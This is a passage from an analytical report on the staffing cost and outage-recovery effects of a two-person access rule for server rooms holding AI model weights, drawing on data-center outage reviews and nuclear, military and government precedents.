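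The best public evidence comes from the reviews that operators publish after large outages, though few of them mention staffing or access.

### Azure Australia East, August 2023

On 30 August 2023, lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles from a group of Microsoft data centers in Sydney. The voltage dip stopped the chillers, rooftop machines that cool the water for the server halls. Some restarted by themselves, but 13 did not, so staff went up to the roofs and began restarting them one at a time, building by building. When they reached the last five, the water in the pipes was so hot that a safety mechanism blocked the restart. Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*, which quotes Microsoft's final review, gives most of the times below. The 08:43 and 11:15 entries come from Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023).

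| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:41 | Voltage dip stops the chillers (6:41 p.m. in Sydney) |
| 08:43 | Five chillers serving two data halls fail to restart |
| 10:30 | Customers begin to lose service |
| 11:15 | Staff have tried several times to restart the five chillers, without success |
| 11:34 | Staff begin shutting down the remaining equipment in the two halls remotely |
| 12:12 | Chillers running again |
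| 13:30 | Hall temperatures back to normal |
| 15:10 | Power back on throughout both halls |
| 22:40 | Most services working |
| 3 September, 20:00 | Last services recovered |

Microsoft said in its preliminary review that night staffing was "insufficient to restart the chillers in a timely manner", according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. Microsoft then temporarily increased the night team from three people to seven.

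In its final review, Microsoft partly withdrew that explanation. The figure of three covered only the staff who could reset chillers, and other employees were on site. Microsoft also concluded that three would have been enough if they had gone first to the chillers with the most heat to remove. It adopted that order for future resets and changed the control software so that chillers should restart automatically.

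The restart order probably mattered more than the headcount. The two overheated halls needed four working chillers. According to iTnews, the dip stopped all five that were running, and only one of the two on standby worked. If that one kept going, three successful restarts would have been enough. Three people working alone could have done them at the same time, while a single pair would have needed three times as long.

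A two-person rule for rooms that hold model weights would not have slowed this recovery, because the chillers were on the roof. The rule would have slowed it only if the operator had applied it to the whole site.

### Twenty restarts

The same arithmetic works for any set of manual tasks that fall due together. If N machines each need t minutes of work and c crews are available, the time to finish is

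$$T = t\left\lceil \frac{N}{c} \right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Suppose a fault leaves 20 machines that each take 10 minutes to restart. Four people working alone restart five each and finish in 50 minutes. Under a task-level rule, they work in two pairs that restart ten machines each and finish in 100 minutes.

| People on shift | Working alone | In pairs, task-level rule |
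|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 6 | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |

If the machines overheat after an hour, four people working alone can restart all 20 in time, but two pairs can restart only 12. Three pairs, the shift chosen earlier for the example site, can restart 18, and four pairs can restart all 20.

If the 20 machines are chillers, pumps or breakers outside the protected rooms, the two-person rule adds no time, because people can work on them alone and four people finish in 50 minutes. If five of the 20 machines are inside the protected rooms, the same four people need 70 minutes.

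A room-level rule usually adds less time than a task-level one. Two people who enter together can each restart a different machine, so four people still finish in 50 minutes if every room has an even number of machines to restart. If the 20 machines are in 20 separate rooms, the time goes back up to 100 minutes.

At $300,000 an hour for the whole example site, recovering 20 minutes faster with four pairs instead of three saves $100,000 per outage. That saving alone doesn't justify a fourth pair, which costs $1.2 million a year. Missing the heat deadline costs much more. In Sydney, 3.6 hours passed between the start of the shutdown and the return of full power, and the same delay across the example site would cost about $1.1 million. The fourth pair would pay for itself only if it prevented roughly one such shutdown a year. Keeping cleared people on call nearby is cheaper, but they may arrive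 after the deadline.

The electrical system sometimes limits how fast a site can recover. Facebook (2021) reported dips in power use of tens of megawatts at individual data centers during its global outage that October, and warned that bringing everything back at once could damage equipment or cause new crashes. A site that can safely switch on only one bank of servers every ten minutes needs 200 minutes for 20 banks, and one pair can keep up with that pace.

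### Facebook, October 2021

The Facebook outage is the clearest public case of physical security slowing a recovery. It began around 11:39 a.m. Eastern Time on 4 October 2021 and ended that evening, according to Communications of the ACM. During routine maintenance, an engineer ran a command meant to measure spare capacity, but it disconnected the network linking all the company's data centers. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug. Facebook's address servers then withdrew from the internet, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centers.

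During Facebook's outage, engineers lost both their normal remote access and the backup route, and many of their diagnostic tools stopped working. Facebook sent people to the data centers to find the fault and restart systems. In its review, the company wrote that these buildings are hard to get into, that the equipment is hard to modify even with physical access, and that activating the secure access procedures took "extra time". It did not report how many minutes this took or how many people were involved, so outsiders can't separate the delay in entering the buildings from the delay in working on the equipment.

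Santosh Janardhan, the vice president who wrote the review, considered the tradeoff worthwhile because the extra security helps every day and such outages should be rare. He promised better testing, more drills and greater resilience, but did not propose loosening the access rules.

Bisnow, a property news site, reported that the outage also affected the keycard system. It relayed an unconfirmed account from an insider, who said that the people with physical access did not know how to fix the fault. A two-person rule could make this problem worse, because the network specialist who understands the fault may have no clearance and so need one or two escorts. A site can prepare by clearing a few network specialists in advance and keeping a wired phone in each room so that an expert elsewhere can guide the pair.

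The doors have to work during an outage. Thiergart and colleagues require interlocking double doors with multi-factor authentication at every entrance and exit of a Red Zone. If those checks depend on a server that is down, a cleared pair could be locked out. Guards would need a printed list of cleared staff and a manual way to open the doors.

### Power and cooling failures since 2025

Cooling also failed at a CyrusOne data center in Aurora, Illinois, that hosts trading for the exchange company CME. The day before Thanksgiving 2025, on-site staff and contractors switched the cooling towers to cold-weather mode. CyrusOne admitted in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) that they did not follow the standard procedure for draining the towers. The cooling system was overloaded by the next day, and the first attempts to fix it made the problem worse.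 Trading stopped for more than ten hours.

CyrusOne did not publish the number of people on site. Carrier Management (2025) reported that CyrusOne had outsourced facilities work at about 50 North American data centers, and that some prospective tenants had gone elsewhere partly because they wanted more of the landlord's own employees on hand in an emergency. CyrusOne installed more backup cooling after the outage, according to Reuters' *Data center operator CyrusOne adds more cooling after outage, Bloomberg News reports* (2025). Several people evidently took part in the mistake, so having more than one person present did not prevent it.

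Batteries can leave staff less time to respond than rising heat does. On 7 February 2026, a transformer failed at a Microsoft data center in the western United States. The generators started, but a faulty control system did not switch the servers over to them. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records the transformer failure at 07:54 UTC and the first effect on customers at 07:58, after the batteries had run down. No technician, alone or in a pair, could have done much in those four minutes, because the entry checks assumed earlier take 15 minutes.

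Staff had 90% of the racks running on generators by 09:31 and the rest by 11:29. Some storage servers then failed to start, and the recovery software had no automatic remedy, so people had to intervene manually. Storage recovered at 19:05, more than seven hours after the power came back. Microsoft gave no headcount and did not say whether people did the manual work at the racks or over the network. Its fixes covered the control system and the order of recovery, not staffing.

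Staff can gain time by switching servers off, since servers produce little heat when they are off. Microsoft did this in Sydney, and Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) did it when a failed backup power unit stopped all its chillers and water pumps. This would be harder to do remotely at an SL5 site, because the control room that can shut servers down would have to be in a Red Zone and follow the two-person rule itself. Staff could avoid this by cutting the power at breakers outside the zone.

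AI halls will probably leave staff less time to respond than the halls in Sydney did. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, by the engineering consultancy Cundall, explains that liquid-cooled systems carry far more heat and tend to have less capacity to absorb it when cooling stops. Where the limit is a few minutes, recovery depends on automatic restarts and shutdowns, and pairing technicians makes little difference. Pairing matters most when staff have perhaps half an hour to two hours.

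### The Daejeon fire, September 2025

A fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon began while an outside crew was working in a secured server room. At about 8:20 p.m. on 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire as workers were moving batteries out of the fifth-floor room to separate them from the computers. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Deploy Lithium Battery Investigators* reported that 13 people were on site and that police questioned seven from the battery contractor who had been in the server room.

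Firefighters took about ten hours to control the fire. They could not use large amounts of water because of fears for the government's data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. RTHK (2025) reported that extreme heat also held them back. All 709 government systems at the center went down. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a paper by the national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), records that staff had restored 693 of them in Daejeon by 14 November. The remaining systems moved to another center in Daegu, and recovery was complete on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

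State auditors published their findings in September 2026. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reported that the contractor had passed the job through another company to two unlicensed firms, which worked without safety measures. The data center had also refused a fire safety inspection. *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다*, in the Korean newspaper 세계일보, adds that a manager ordered the refusal because the rooms were a security zone. Yet the center had not checked which company the battery workers came from or whether it was licensed.

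After the fire started, staff reported it and called the fire service, but they did not cut the power or hand over waterproof covers for the equipment, both of which their emergency manual required. The manual was stored on a PC, according to *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* (김, 2026). A site that bans laptops from its server rooms has a particular reason to keep printed emergency instructions at the door.

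No public account blames a two-person rule for any of this, and with 13 people present, a second person was available. Security kept the fire inspectors out, but nobody can tell whether their visit would have prevented the fire, which began with careless battery work.

### Where the hands-on work was

The location of the broken equipment largely decides whether a rule for weight-holding rooms would have slowed the recovery.

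| Outage | Work that needed people on site | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, Sydney, 2023 | Restarting chillers on the roof | No |
| Facebook, 2021 | Finding the fault and restarting systems inside data centers | Yes, if the network equipment shares a room with the weights |
| CyrusOne, 2025 | Correcting the cooling system | Probably not |
| Azure, western US, 2026 | Repairing power controls, and possibly restarting storage servers | Not for the power, but possibly for the storage |
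| Daejeon, 2025 | Cutting power, protecting equipment and fighting a fire in a server room | Yes, without an emergency exception |

An outage in August 2026 fits the same pattern. MICE (2026), an internet exchange in Minnesota, circulated a data center operator's report that old wiring in a shared electrical room had sent an emergency power-off signal. Local staff did the resets and removed the wiring. If a two-person rule covered only rooms that hold model weights, one person could still do that work.

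These cases show that heat can build up faster than a small team can respond and that access controls can slow engineers down. They don't show how often either happens, because they are unusual in mentioning staffing or access. Operators also choose what to publish, and Microsoft's change of explanation is a reason for caution about any first account. None of the reviews compares single technicians with pairs, but a company could measure the difference by timing the same restart drill both ways. Facebook already simulates the loss of entire data centers, so timing the entries would add little cost.

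### Who may suspend the rule

The SL5 draft's entry control contains no emergency exception. The closest warning is in its dual authorization control, where NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals "when immediate responses are necessary to ensure public and environmental safety". NIST wrote this about approving commands, but the same concern applies when someone is hurt behind a locked door.

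The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more complete provision in 10 CFR 73.55, its physical security rule for power reactors. In an emergency, a plant may suspend security measures when this is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no permitted action that would give equal protection is immediately apparent. At a minimum, a licensed senior operator must approve the suspension beforehand. The plant must restore the measures as soon as conditions permit, and report and document what it did. A similar clause covers severe weather that endangers the guards.

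The nuclear provision gives the decision to someone who is at the plant on every shift. An AI company that reserved the decision for its chief security officer might lose critical minutes trying to reach them by phone, and the phones might be down too. The provision covers danger to people, and neither it nor NIST's warning mentions lost computing time. Since RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of uptime, restarting an overheated cluster would have to follow the two-person rule, and the restart times calculated above would apply in full.

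The next table sets out a possible policy for the example site on these principles.

| Situation | Who may suspend the rule | Record | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, or someone hurt inside | Anyone present, who then tells the shift supervisor | Door log, camera footage and a list of everyone who entered | Inspect the whole room |
| Leak or electrical fault that could hurt people | Shift supervisor | The same, plus the supervisor's written reason and start and end times | Inspect every machine the person could have reached |
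| Cooling or power lost, nobody in danger | Nobody | Usual entry log | None beyond the usual |

The first row has to cover the case where one member of a pair collapses. The other is then alone with the servers, and shouldn't have to leave their colleague to comply with the rule.

If the example site has eight rooms, each holds about 1,560 servers. At the five minutes per server assumed earlier for RAND's inspections, checking one room afterwards takes 130 hours of labor, worth about $9,000, or 22 hours for a team of six. The inspectors can look for swapped cables or hidden devices while the servers run. If the company kept the room switched off until they finished, the idle GPUs would cost about $800,000. Camera footage showing which racks the person approached could cut both costs sharply.

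### Fire crews

Fire crews can't wait for clearance checks, and a cleared technician without protective equipment can't escort them into a burning room. The guards can open the doors, keep everyone else away and get a list of names from the fire commander. When the crew leaves, the company treats the room as entered by uncleared people and inspects it before returning to normal. The nuclear rule requires plants to give authorized emergency personnel prompt access to the affected areas.

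Before a fire, crews need to know where the batteries are and how to cut the power. After the Daejeon fire in South Korea, a lawmaker pointed out that the site surveys firefighters rely on don't list lithium batteries, The Asia Business Daily reported. A protected site could give the fire service a floor plan that shows batteries, shutoffs and doors but not which servers hold the weights.

Letting inspectors in costs little. On the strict reading of the two-person rule, a four-hour inspection would take two authorized people, or eight hours of labor worth about $550. The Daejeon center reported direct losses of 59.7 billion won, roughly $43 million at 1,400 won to the dollar. A study commissioned by the auditors estimated the total at 351.1 billion won, including the cost to society.

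## How nuclear and government facilities budget for the second person

People who handle nuclear weapons, bomb-grade material and secret codes have worked in pairs for decades, but government budgets usually don't list the cost of the second person separately. Most agencies set a minimum crew for each shift, pay the whole crew from one account, and never record what the work would cost with one fewer person. The best exception is from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants. In 2012 its staff estimated the hours and dollars a two-person rule would require at each plant.

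### Pricing the rule at a fuel plant

The figures come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for Proposed Rule* (2012). The proposal would have required plants that enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel to have two qualified people present whenever they sealed a container of nuclear material, took a physical inventory, transferred material, or handled it without other control or monitoring.

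For a plant that makes fuel for commercial reactors, the staff started with $48.80, the average hourly wage of a nuclear engineer. They multiplied it by 1.5 to cover insurance, pensions and other benefits, which gave $73.20 an hour. They estimated that the rule would take 1,500 more hours of labor a year, or $109,800. Training the workers would take a one-time 500 hours, or $36,600.

To combine the two costs, the staff converted them to a present value, the sum a plant would need today to cover its bills as they fall due. At a discount rate of 7% over ten years, the calculation for one fuel plant is

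$$36{,}600 + 109{,}800 \times \frac{1 - 1.07^{-10}}{0.07} \approx 808{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

It comes to about $973,000 at 3%, the other rate the staff used. The staff also estimated this for three other kinds of plant.

| Type of plant | Plants | Added hours per plant, per year | Yearly cost per plant | One-time training per plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for commercial reactors | 3 | 1,500 | $109,800 | $36,600 |
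| Uranium enrichment | 4 | 500 | $36,600 | $36,600 |
| Material of moderate strategic significance | 1 | 1,000 | $73,200 | $36,600 |
| Bomb-grade material | 3 | 750 | $54,900 | $10,980 |

Four of these 11 plants were not yet operating. Together, the 11 would have paid about $714,000 a year, or 91% of the yearly cost of a package that also tightened record-keeping.

The wage is probably a little high, because many of the people who seal containers and count fuel are not engineers. The estimate of hours is weaker, because it uses round numbers that are not based on counts of seals, inventories or transfers. The staff drew on their own experience, working groups and databases, and asked the public to comment on the assumptions.

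The 1,500 hours come to about four hours a day, or 86% of one full-time employee. The staff didn't apply a relief factor, because nobody has to stand by for this work. A plant can plan its inventory months ahead, and a container sealed by a pair may stay shut for years.

The hours also leave out pairing that plants already did. Plants with bomb-grade material got half as many added hours as the commercial fuel plants, and less training, because many of their operations already took two people. The plants with bomb-grade material may well spend more on second people in total. A data center could easily misread a figure like the 750 hours as the full cost of the rule.

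Elsewhere in the same analysis, the staff handled this problem by calculating a range. They didn't know how well reactor sites already tracked their nuclear material, so they priced a new tracking requirement twice, once with full credit for existing systems and once with none. The whole package would cost the industry $786,095 a year with the credit and $800,369 without it. The staff didn't calculate a range for the two-person rule, where it would have made much more difference.

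### Why the Commission dropped it

The proposal never took effect. In 2013 the commissioners voted against publishing it because the staff had not done a backfit analysis, which tests whether a new requirement for existing plants would add enough protection to justify its cost. In *Notation Vote Response Sheet*, the record of those votes, Macfarlane supported pairing as a defense against insiders but still voted no. Commissioner William Ostendorff cited the staff's own cost estimate as evidence that the rule was more than an administrative revision. That estimate, roughly $110,000 a year per fuel plant, was therefore enough to require a formal justification.

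NRC staff removed the two-person provision instead of continuing to analyze it (Schneidmiller, 2019, *NRC Terminates Long-Running Rulemaking on Special Nuclear Material Accounting*). The commissioners ended the rest of the rulemaking in April 2019, after it had cost just over $2 million, enough to pay for the second person at all 11 plants for almost three years.

The Commission's staff kept the rule's cost low by leaving out reactors, where fuel assemblies are so large and heavy that one person is unlikely to remove any undetected. If the 65 reactor sites had each needed 1,500 hours, the rule would have cost another $7.1 million a year. An AI company faces a similar choice in deciding whether to apply the SL5 draft's entry rule only to server rooms or to every Red Zone, including offices.

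### Who counts as the second person

How a rule defines a pair can change the cost as much as the number of rooms does. The Energy Department has used a two-person rule at its nuclear sites for decades. Macfarlane quotes its definition, which requires the two people to have an unobstructed view of each other, the protected items, or both, and to be able to detect unauthorized actions.

Requiring the two people to stay in sight of each other is stricter than a room-level rule, because racks taller than a person separate the aisles in a large server hall, and technicians in different aisles usually can't see each other. If the example site's single hall has 20 aisles and each counts as a separate room, the formula used earlier for lone workers gives 1.8 companions at any moment instead of 0.27. Their time would total about 15,900 hours a year and cost nearly $1.1 million, almost as much as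 under a task-level rule. Under a plain room-level rule, the companions' time was worth $160,000 and came out of idle hours.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proposal required the second person to know enough to tell whether the first was following the correct procedure, though it did not require a line of sight between them. Like the Defense Department's 2025 rule for cloud escorts, this knowledge requirement would exclude an $18-an-hour escort hired mainly for a security clearance.

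Existing rules leave plants more choice in how they monitor areas holding the most sensitive nuclear material. The federal regulations on eCFR require plants to detect unauthorized placement and movement inside these areas, and a related rule on FindLaw refers to a duty to have methods of observing people there. Neither passage specifies a second person. Plants with bomb-grade material already have internal procedures much like the two-person rule, which help them meet a separate requirement to detect falsified records.

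### Minimum crews at power reactors

Minimum numbers on duty mostly determine security staffing at power reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024) estimates that a site needs 50 armed responders to keep the required ten on each shift, which costs $5 million a year at $100,000 each. Morgan Lewis' *Proposed Rulemaking for Physical Security for Advanced Reactors* (2018), a law firm's summary of an earlier staff proposal, puts the guard force at more than $5 million a year per site, and a Nuclear Regulatory Commission paper attributes about $5 million to the minimum number of responders. These estimates are probably not independent, since they all originate with the same agency.

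Fifty people for ten positions is a relief factor of five, the same as the factor derived earlier from leave and training. Each position costs $500,000 a year, compared with $600,000 for a technician's post at the example site. The Commission's figure is in 2021 dollars, so adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap.

The staff estimated the cost of a second alarm station in the same way. Reactors need two stations so that one can take over if attackers disable the other. The second costs at least $1 million to build and tens of thousands of dollars a year to maintain. Keeping one person in it at all hours takes about five employees, who cost $500,000 a year, so two years of staffing costs as much as the minimum for construction. The Commission's proposal would let some new reactors share an off-site station that serves several sites. If five reactors shared one, each would pay about $100,000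 a year for staffing.

Some published savings are hard to compare because they may be per employee or per position on duty. *Security Regulations Pose Economic Challenge for SMRs*, an article from the think tank American Action Forum, estimates that a plant would save about $273,000 a year for each armed responder it eliminated. By the Commission's figures, the saving would be $100,000 for one employee or $500,000 for one position on duty. The think tank's estimate equals about $31 for every hour of the year, so it may cover a full post at a guard's hourly pay, without much of the overhead. Anyone pricing a two-person rule should check whether "one more guard" means one person on the payroll or one person always present.

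Reactor sites can't use these guards as the second person because federal rules bar the ten responders from any duty that would interfere with their response to an attack. An AI company that wanted to use guards this way would probably have to hire extra ones too. At the Commission's rate, pairing each of four technicians with an additional guard would cost $2 million a year, compared with $2.4 million for four more technicians. The saving is small, and the guards couldn't do any of the repairs.

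The control room staffing requirement is the closest thing a running reactor has to a two-person rule. A senior operator must be in the room, and another licensed operator must be at the controls. Plants pay for both as part of the operating crew. The requirement exists for safety, so it doesn't appear as a security cost.

Working-hour limits make shortages harder to cover. The Commission bars operators and guards at reactors from working more than 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48, or 72 in any seven days. Someone who works a 16-hour double shift on Monday to cover for an absent colleague can't work another on Tuesday, because the two would total 32 hours in 48. A plant therefore needs several people willing to take turns covering absences. AI companies have no such legal limit, but their staff face the same fatigue, and a company that adopted the limit would need a somewhat larger roster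 than the 11% overtime calculation for one vacancy suggests.

Plants and their regulator have tried for years to reduce these minimums. In 2018, the Commission's staff expected to finish a rule for advanced reactors within 44 months of getting approval to start. They got approval that November, so they would have finished in mid-2022, but their cost analysis for the proposed rule is dated July 2024. The staff estimated that fewer responders, an off-site alarm station and related changes could save over $200 million in present value, though plants could have sought the same savings through individual exemptions.

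The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposes a much broader revision of security and fitness-for-duty rules. The agency says it would reduce the burden on plants while keeping them adequately protected. Its press release, *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements*, describes a move from prescriptive to performance-based requirements, which generally means that a plant has to show its security works instead of meeting a fixed headcount. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the clear aim is to save reactor owners money. Whoever is right, guard numbers are an obvious place to look for savings because each position requires five salaries. A two-person rule at an AI company would face the same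 pressure, without a regulator to defend it.

### Nuclear weapons sites

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons, has recently spent on the order of $1 billion a year on security. Guard forces are the largest expense, and the security budget also has lines for alarms and barriers, information security, personnel vetting and the tracking of nuclear material. It has no line for two-person rules. The second person is often another production worker or material handler, whose pay probably comes from the budget of the program doing the work.

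If two technicians have to take a weapon component out of a vault, the program schedules both and counts their hours as part of the cost of the job, so the second person doesn't appear as a separate expense. Outsiders therefore can't work out the cost of the rule by comparing security budgets. Similarly, if an AI company's hardware team supplied the pairs, the security budget would stay flat while the repair budget rose by $1.2 million or more.

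The cost of vetting is a little easier to estimate. Workers with access to weapons or large quantities of bomb-grade material have to be in the department's Human Reliability Program, which screens them for medical, psychological and security problems that could make them unsafe or untrustworthy. They need a security clearance, and every year they have a medical assessment and reviews by supervisors, managers and security officials. They also take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. A supervisor who has reason to doubt someone's reliability must remove that person from the work immediately.

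No well-known public figure exists for the program's cost per person, but a rough estimate is about $3,300 a year. This assumes that the yearly checks take ten hours of a technician's time, worth about $690, plus $1,500 for doctors, psychologists and laboratories. It also includes a government background investigation for a top-level clearance, which has cost roughly $5,500 in recent years, or $1,100 a year if the employee stays for five. The $13,000 per person allowed earlier for training and vetting would cover this and leave $9,700 for training and the company's own vetting staff. An AI company would lack the government's economies of scale, so its checks might cost several times as much.

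Time may be a tighter constraint than money. The access rule on FindLaw gave nuclear plants 365 days after the Commission approved their amended security plans. After that, only people with federal authorization could enter protected areas unescorted. The plants already had trained staff and a government agency to do the vetting, yet the SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 in six months, half the time the plants had.

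In 2007, guards at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, went on strike for about six weeks, and a replacement force protected the site. The Energy Department could draw on trained people from its other sites. An AI company with only one SL5 site would have no such reserve, and a union or contractor that supplied its only cleared technicians could close the rooms by withdrawing them.

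### Missile crews

The Air Force keeps two officers in each of 45 underground launch control centers for its Minuteman III nuclear missiles. Crews work 24-hour shifts, and an officer normally works about eight a month. One center needs 730 officer-shifts a year (two officers for 365 days). At eight shifts a month, each officer covers 96 a year, so a center needs at least 7.6 officers.

Keeping two officers on alert takes fewer people than the ten employees needed to keep a pair of technicians on duty, mainly because each officer spends more hours at work. An officer's 96 alerts a year come to about 2,300 hours, before travel to remote sites, handovers and training, compared with 1,750 hours for a technician. The two officers can also take turns sleeping. Technicians who repair servers through the night can't do that, so a data center can't copy the staffing ratio.

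In early 2014, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had about 190 launch officers for 15 control centers. That is nearly 13 per center, or about 1.7 times the bare minimum. The extra officers include instructors, evaluators and people away on leave or training. The same ratio would raise the staff needed for a pair of technicians at a data center from ten to 17. Relief factors leave out much of the work of running a crew force, including testing its members.

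Malmstrom also had a sudden shortage in January 2014, when the Air Force suspended dozens of launch officers there during an investigation into cheating on proficiency tests. The number eventually reached 92, almost half the base's launch officers. Each center still needed two people, so the Air Force planned for the remaining officers to work up to ten alerts a month. Going from eight alerts a month to ten covers the loss of a fifth of a crew force. Reserve instructors, other qualified staff, or people from other bases have to cover any further loss.

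An AI company could lose a large part of its roster in the same way if it found that technicians had been signing off checks for each other. If ten people kept one pair on duty around the clock, suspending four would leave six to cover 17,520 hours a year. Each would work 56 hours a week without any leave, which few people would keep up for long. The company would probably have to close the rooms at night, which costs relatively little if repairs can wait until morning.

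### Classified rooms and secret keys

The armed forces and intelligence agencies apply two-person integrity to top secret keying material, the codes that decrypt the government's most sensitive communications. Two authorized people must be present when anyone handles it, and storage normally takes two locks, with no one person able to open both.

The second person costs little because handling takes minutes. Suppose an office opens its safe twice a day for 15 minutes. The second person spends about 180 hours a year there, worth $12,500 at the example site's technician rate. The office asks a cleared colleague to come over, which interrupts that person's work but doesn't require a new hire. The same duty would cost $600,000 a year if nobody else with the right clearance worked nearby and the office had to staff a post for it.

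The government calls a whole room under a two-person rule a "no-lone zone". Its standard glossary of security terms defines this as a space that, when staffed, must hold at least two cleared people who stay in sight of each other. A no-lone zone may therefore be empty, whereas the SL5 draft doesn't make clear whether its rooms may be. If they may, the example site with eight rooms avoids spending an extra $7.2 million a year to keep pairs in the rooms when there is nothing to repair.

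Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US standard for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, lets agencies leave classified material out overnight in an empty approved room if alarms and a fast response force protect it. Agencies can also keep staff in the room around the clock. One guard post can answer alarms from all eight rooms, for about $500,000 a year at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate. Keeping two people inside each room would take 16 posts.

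Uncleared electricians, cleaners and builders need escorts in these rooms. Agencies often use their own cleared staff as escorts, so they lose those employees' regular work instead of paying a bill. During construction, they may hire specialists called construction surveillance technicians to watch the builders, at a cost that appears in the project budget. One escort can sometimes watch several workers in an empty room. Sharing an escort is much harder during a vendor repair in a live server hall, because the escort has to follow what one engineer does inside one machine.

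### Guards billed by the hour

The Federal Protective Service, which guards many US government buildings, hires contract guards and charges the agencies in each building for the guards' hours, plus a fee for its own overhead. An agency that wants a second guard at the door can see the price before it decides.

The hourly rate already includes the relief factor, because the contractor has to cover holidays and sickness. The example site's technician post costs $600,000 a year, or about $68 an hour over 8,760 hours. The site would save money by using a contractor that could supply a cleared, qualified person at any hour for less than that. It would save much more by buying only some of the hours. Having a second person from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. on weekdays takes 3,120 hours a year and would cost about $210,000 at the same rate.

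Billing makes the cost visible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will turn up. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in 2024 that unstaffed guard posts had led to temporary closures of some government offices that serve the public. Under a two-person rule, a missed shift would likewise close a server room. A contract that only refunds missed shifts would return about $550 for eight hours, which is less than the cost of one broken server sitting idle for a day.

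Agencies have also had trouble planning for these bills. In 2011, the Government Accountability Office recommended changes to the Federal Protective Service's fees, partly to help agencies budget for security. An AI company that rents space would have the same problem if its landlord could change the price of a cleared escort during the year.

### The same arithmetic for a GPU hall

A large AI cluster has a steady flow of repairs that fuel plants and missile bases do not. The second person at a fuel plant would work 1,500 extra hours a year. At the example site, with two one-hour visits every hour, the second person's work adds up to 17,520 hours a year, nearly 12 times as many. The table applies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method to the task-level rule, using the example site's labor cost of $120,000 for 1,750 hours. It assumes three pairs on shift and two days of training for each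 of the 30 technicians.

| Item | Fuel plant, 2012 estimate | Example site |
|---|---|---|
| Added hours per year | 1,500 | 17,520 |
| Cost per hour | $73.20 | $68.57 |
| Added labor per year | $109,800 | $1.2 million |
| One-time training | $36,600 | $33,000 |
| Slower repairs, per year | Not included | $150,000 |
| Present value over ten years at 7% | $808,000 | $9.5 million |

The labor figure matches the earlier estimate for three pairs, but it is only half the cost of four pairs, the number that keeps repair waits at five minutes. The Commission's method counts the hours the second person works but not the hours spent waiting for something to break. That is reasonable for an inventory scheduled months ahead, but for repairs needed at random times, it would lead a company to hire too few people or accept a queue it hadn't planned for.

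The method does help with work that already takes two people. If 15 of the example site's 48 daily visits already needed a second technician for 15 minutes of lifting, the rule would add about 44 hours a day instead of 48. That would cut the added labor cost from $1.2 million to about $1.1 million a year. If those 15 visits already took two people for the full hour, the cost would fall to about $830,000. A company could calculate the cost both with full credit for existing pairs and with none, as the Commission's staff did for reactor tracking systems.

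The Commission's estimate for fuel plants does not include lost production, which is costly at other nuclear sites. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $40,000 in sales for every hour it is shut. Reactor operators therefore save much of their maintenance for planned shutdowns every 18 to 24 months, when they bring in hundreds of extra workers. Spares give the operator of a GPU hall roughly the same ability to choose when people go in.

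The relief factor of five and the cost of $500,000 or more per post apply well to a data center because they depend on the length of a year and the price of labor. The fuel plants' 1,500 hours and the missile force's 7.6 officers per pair do not apply as well. A small AI site could still resemble a fuel plant. With a single one-hour visit each day, the second person would work 365 hours a year, which would cost about $25,000 if a cleared colleague is already in the building and can leave other work for an hour. If the site has to keep someone there just for that visit, whenever it comes, the cost is $600,000.

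## Ways to need fewer entries

The second person costs the example site money because people enter about 48 times a day. An operator could reduce that number by making repairs less often, sending in robots, or moving equipment out of the protected rooms. It could also keep the same number of entries and have the second person watch by camera. Some of these options cost more than paying the second person.

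### Leaving broken servers in place

In Project Natick, Microsoft ran servers for two years in a sealed capsule on the seabed, with nobody entering. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that less than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate at comparable sites on land. Microsoft credited the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people, who bump machines and pull the wrong cables. The trial changed both at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping people out. Nobody could repair a failed server until the capsule came up, so its work moved to healthy ones.

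At the example site's failure rate of 0.1% a day, a site that never repaired anything would lose 31% of its servers in the first year. Even if it lost only 1% over two years, as Natick did, it would have an average of about 60 dead servers. At the $210,000 a year assumed earlier for an idle server, those would cost $13 million a year, over five times as much as the most expensive staffing plan. Natick held ordinary cloud servers, which probably fail less often than servers with eight GPUs.

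### Repairing on a schedule

A site can instead let broken servers accumulate and fix them in a scheduled window. Many technicians then work in the room at once, so a room-level rule adds almost no staffing cost. Under a task-level rule, each repair still needs a watcher for just as long, so batching saves only the hours that pairs would otherwise spend on duty waiting for something to break.

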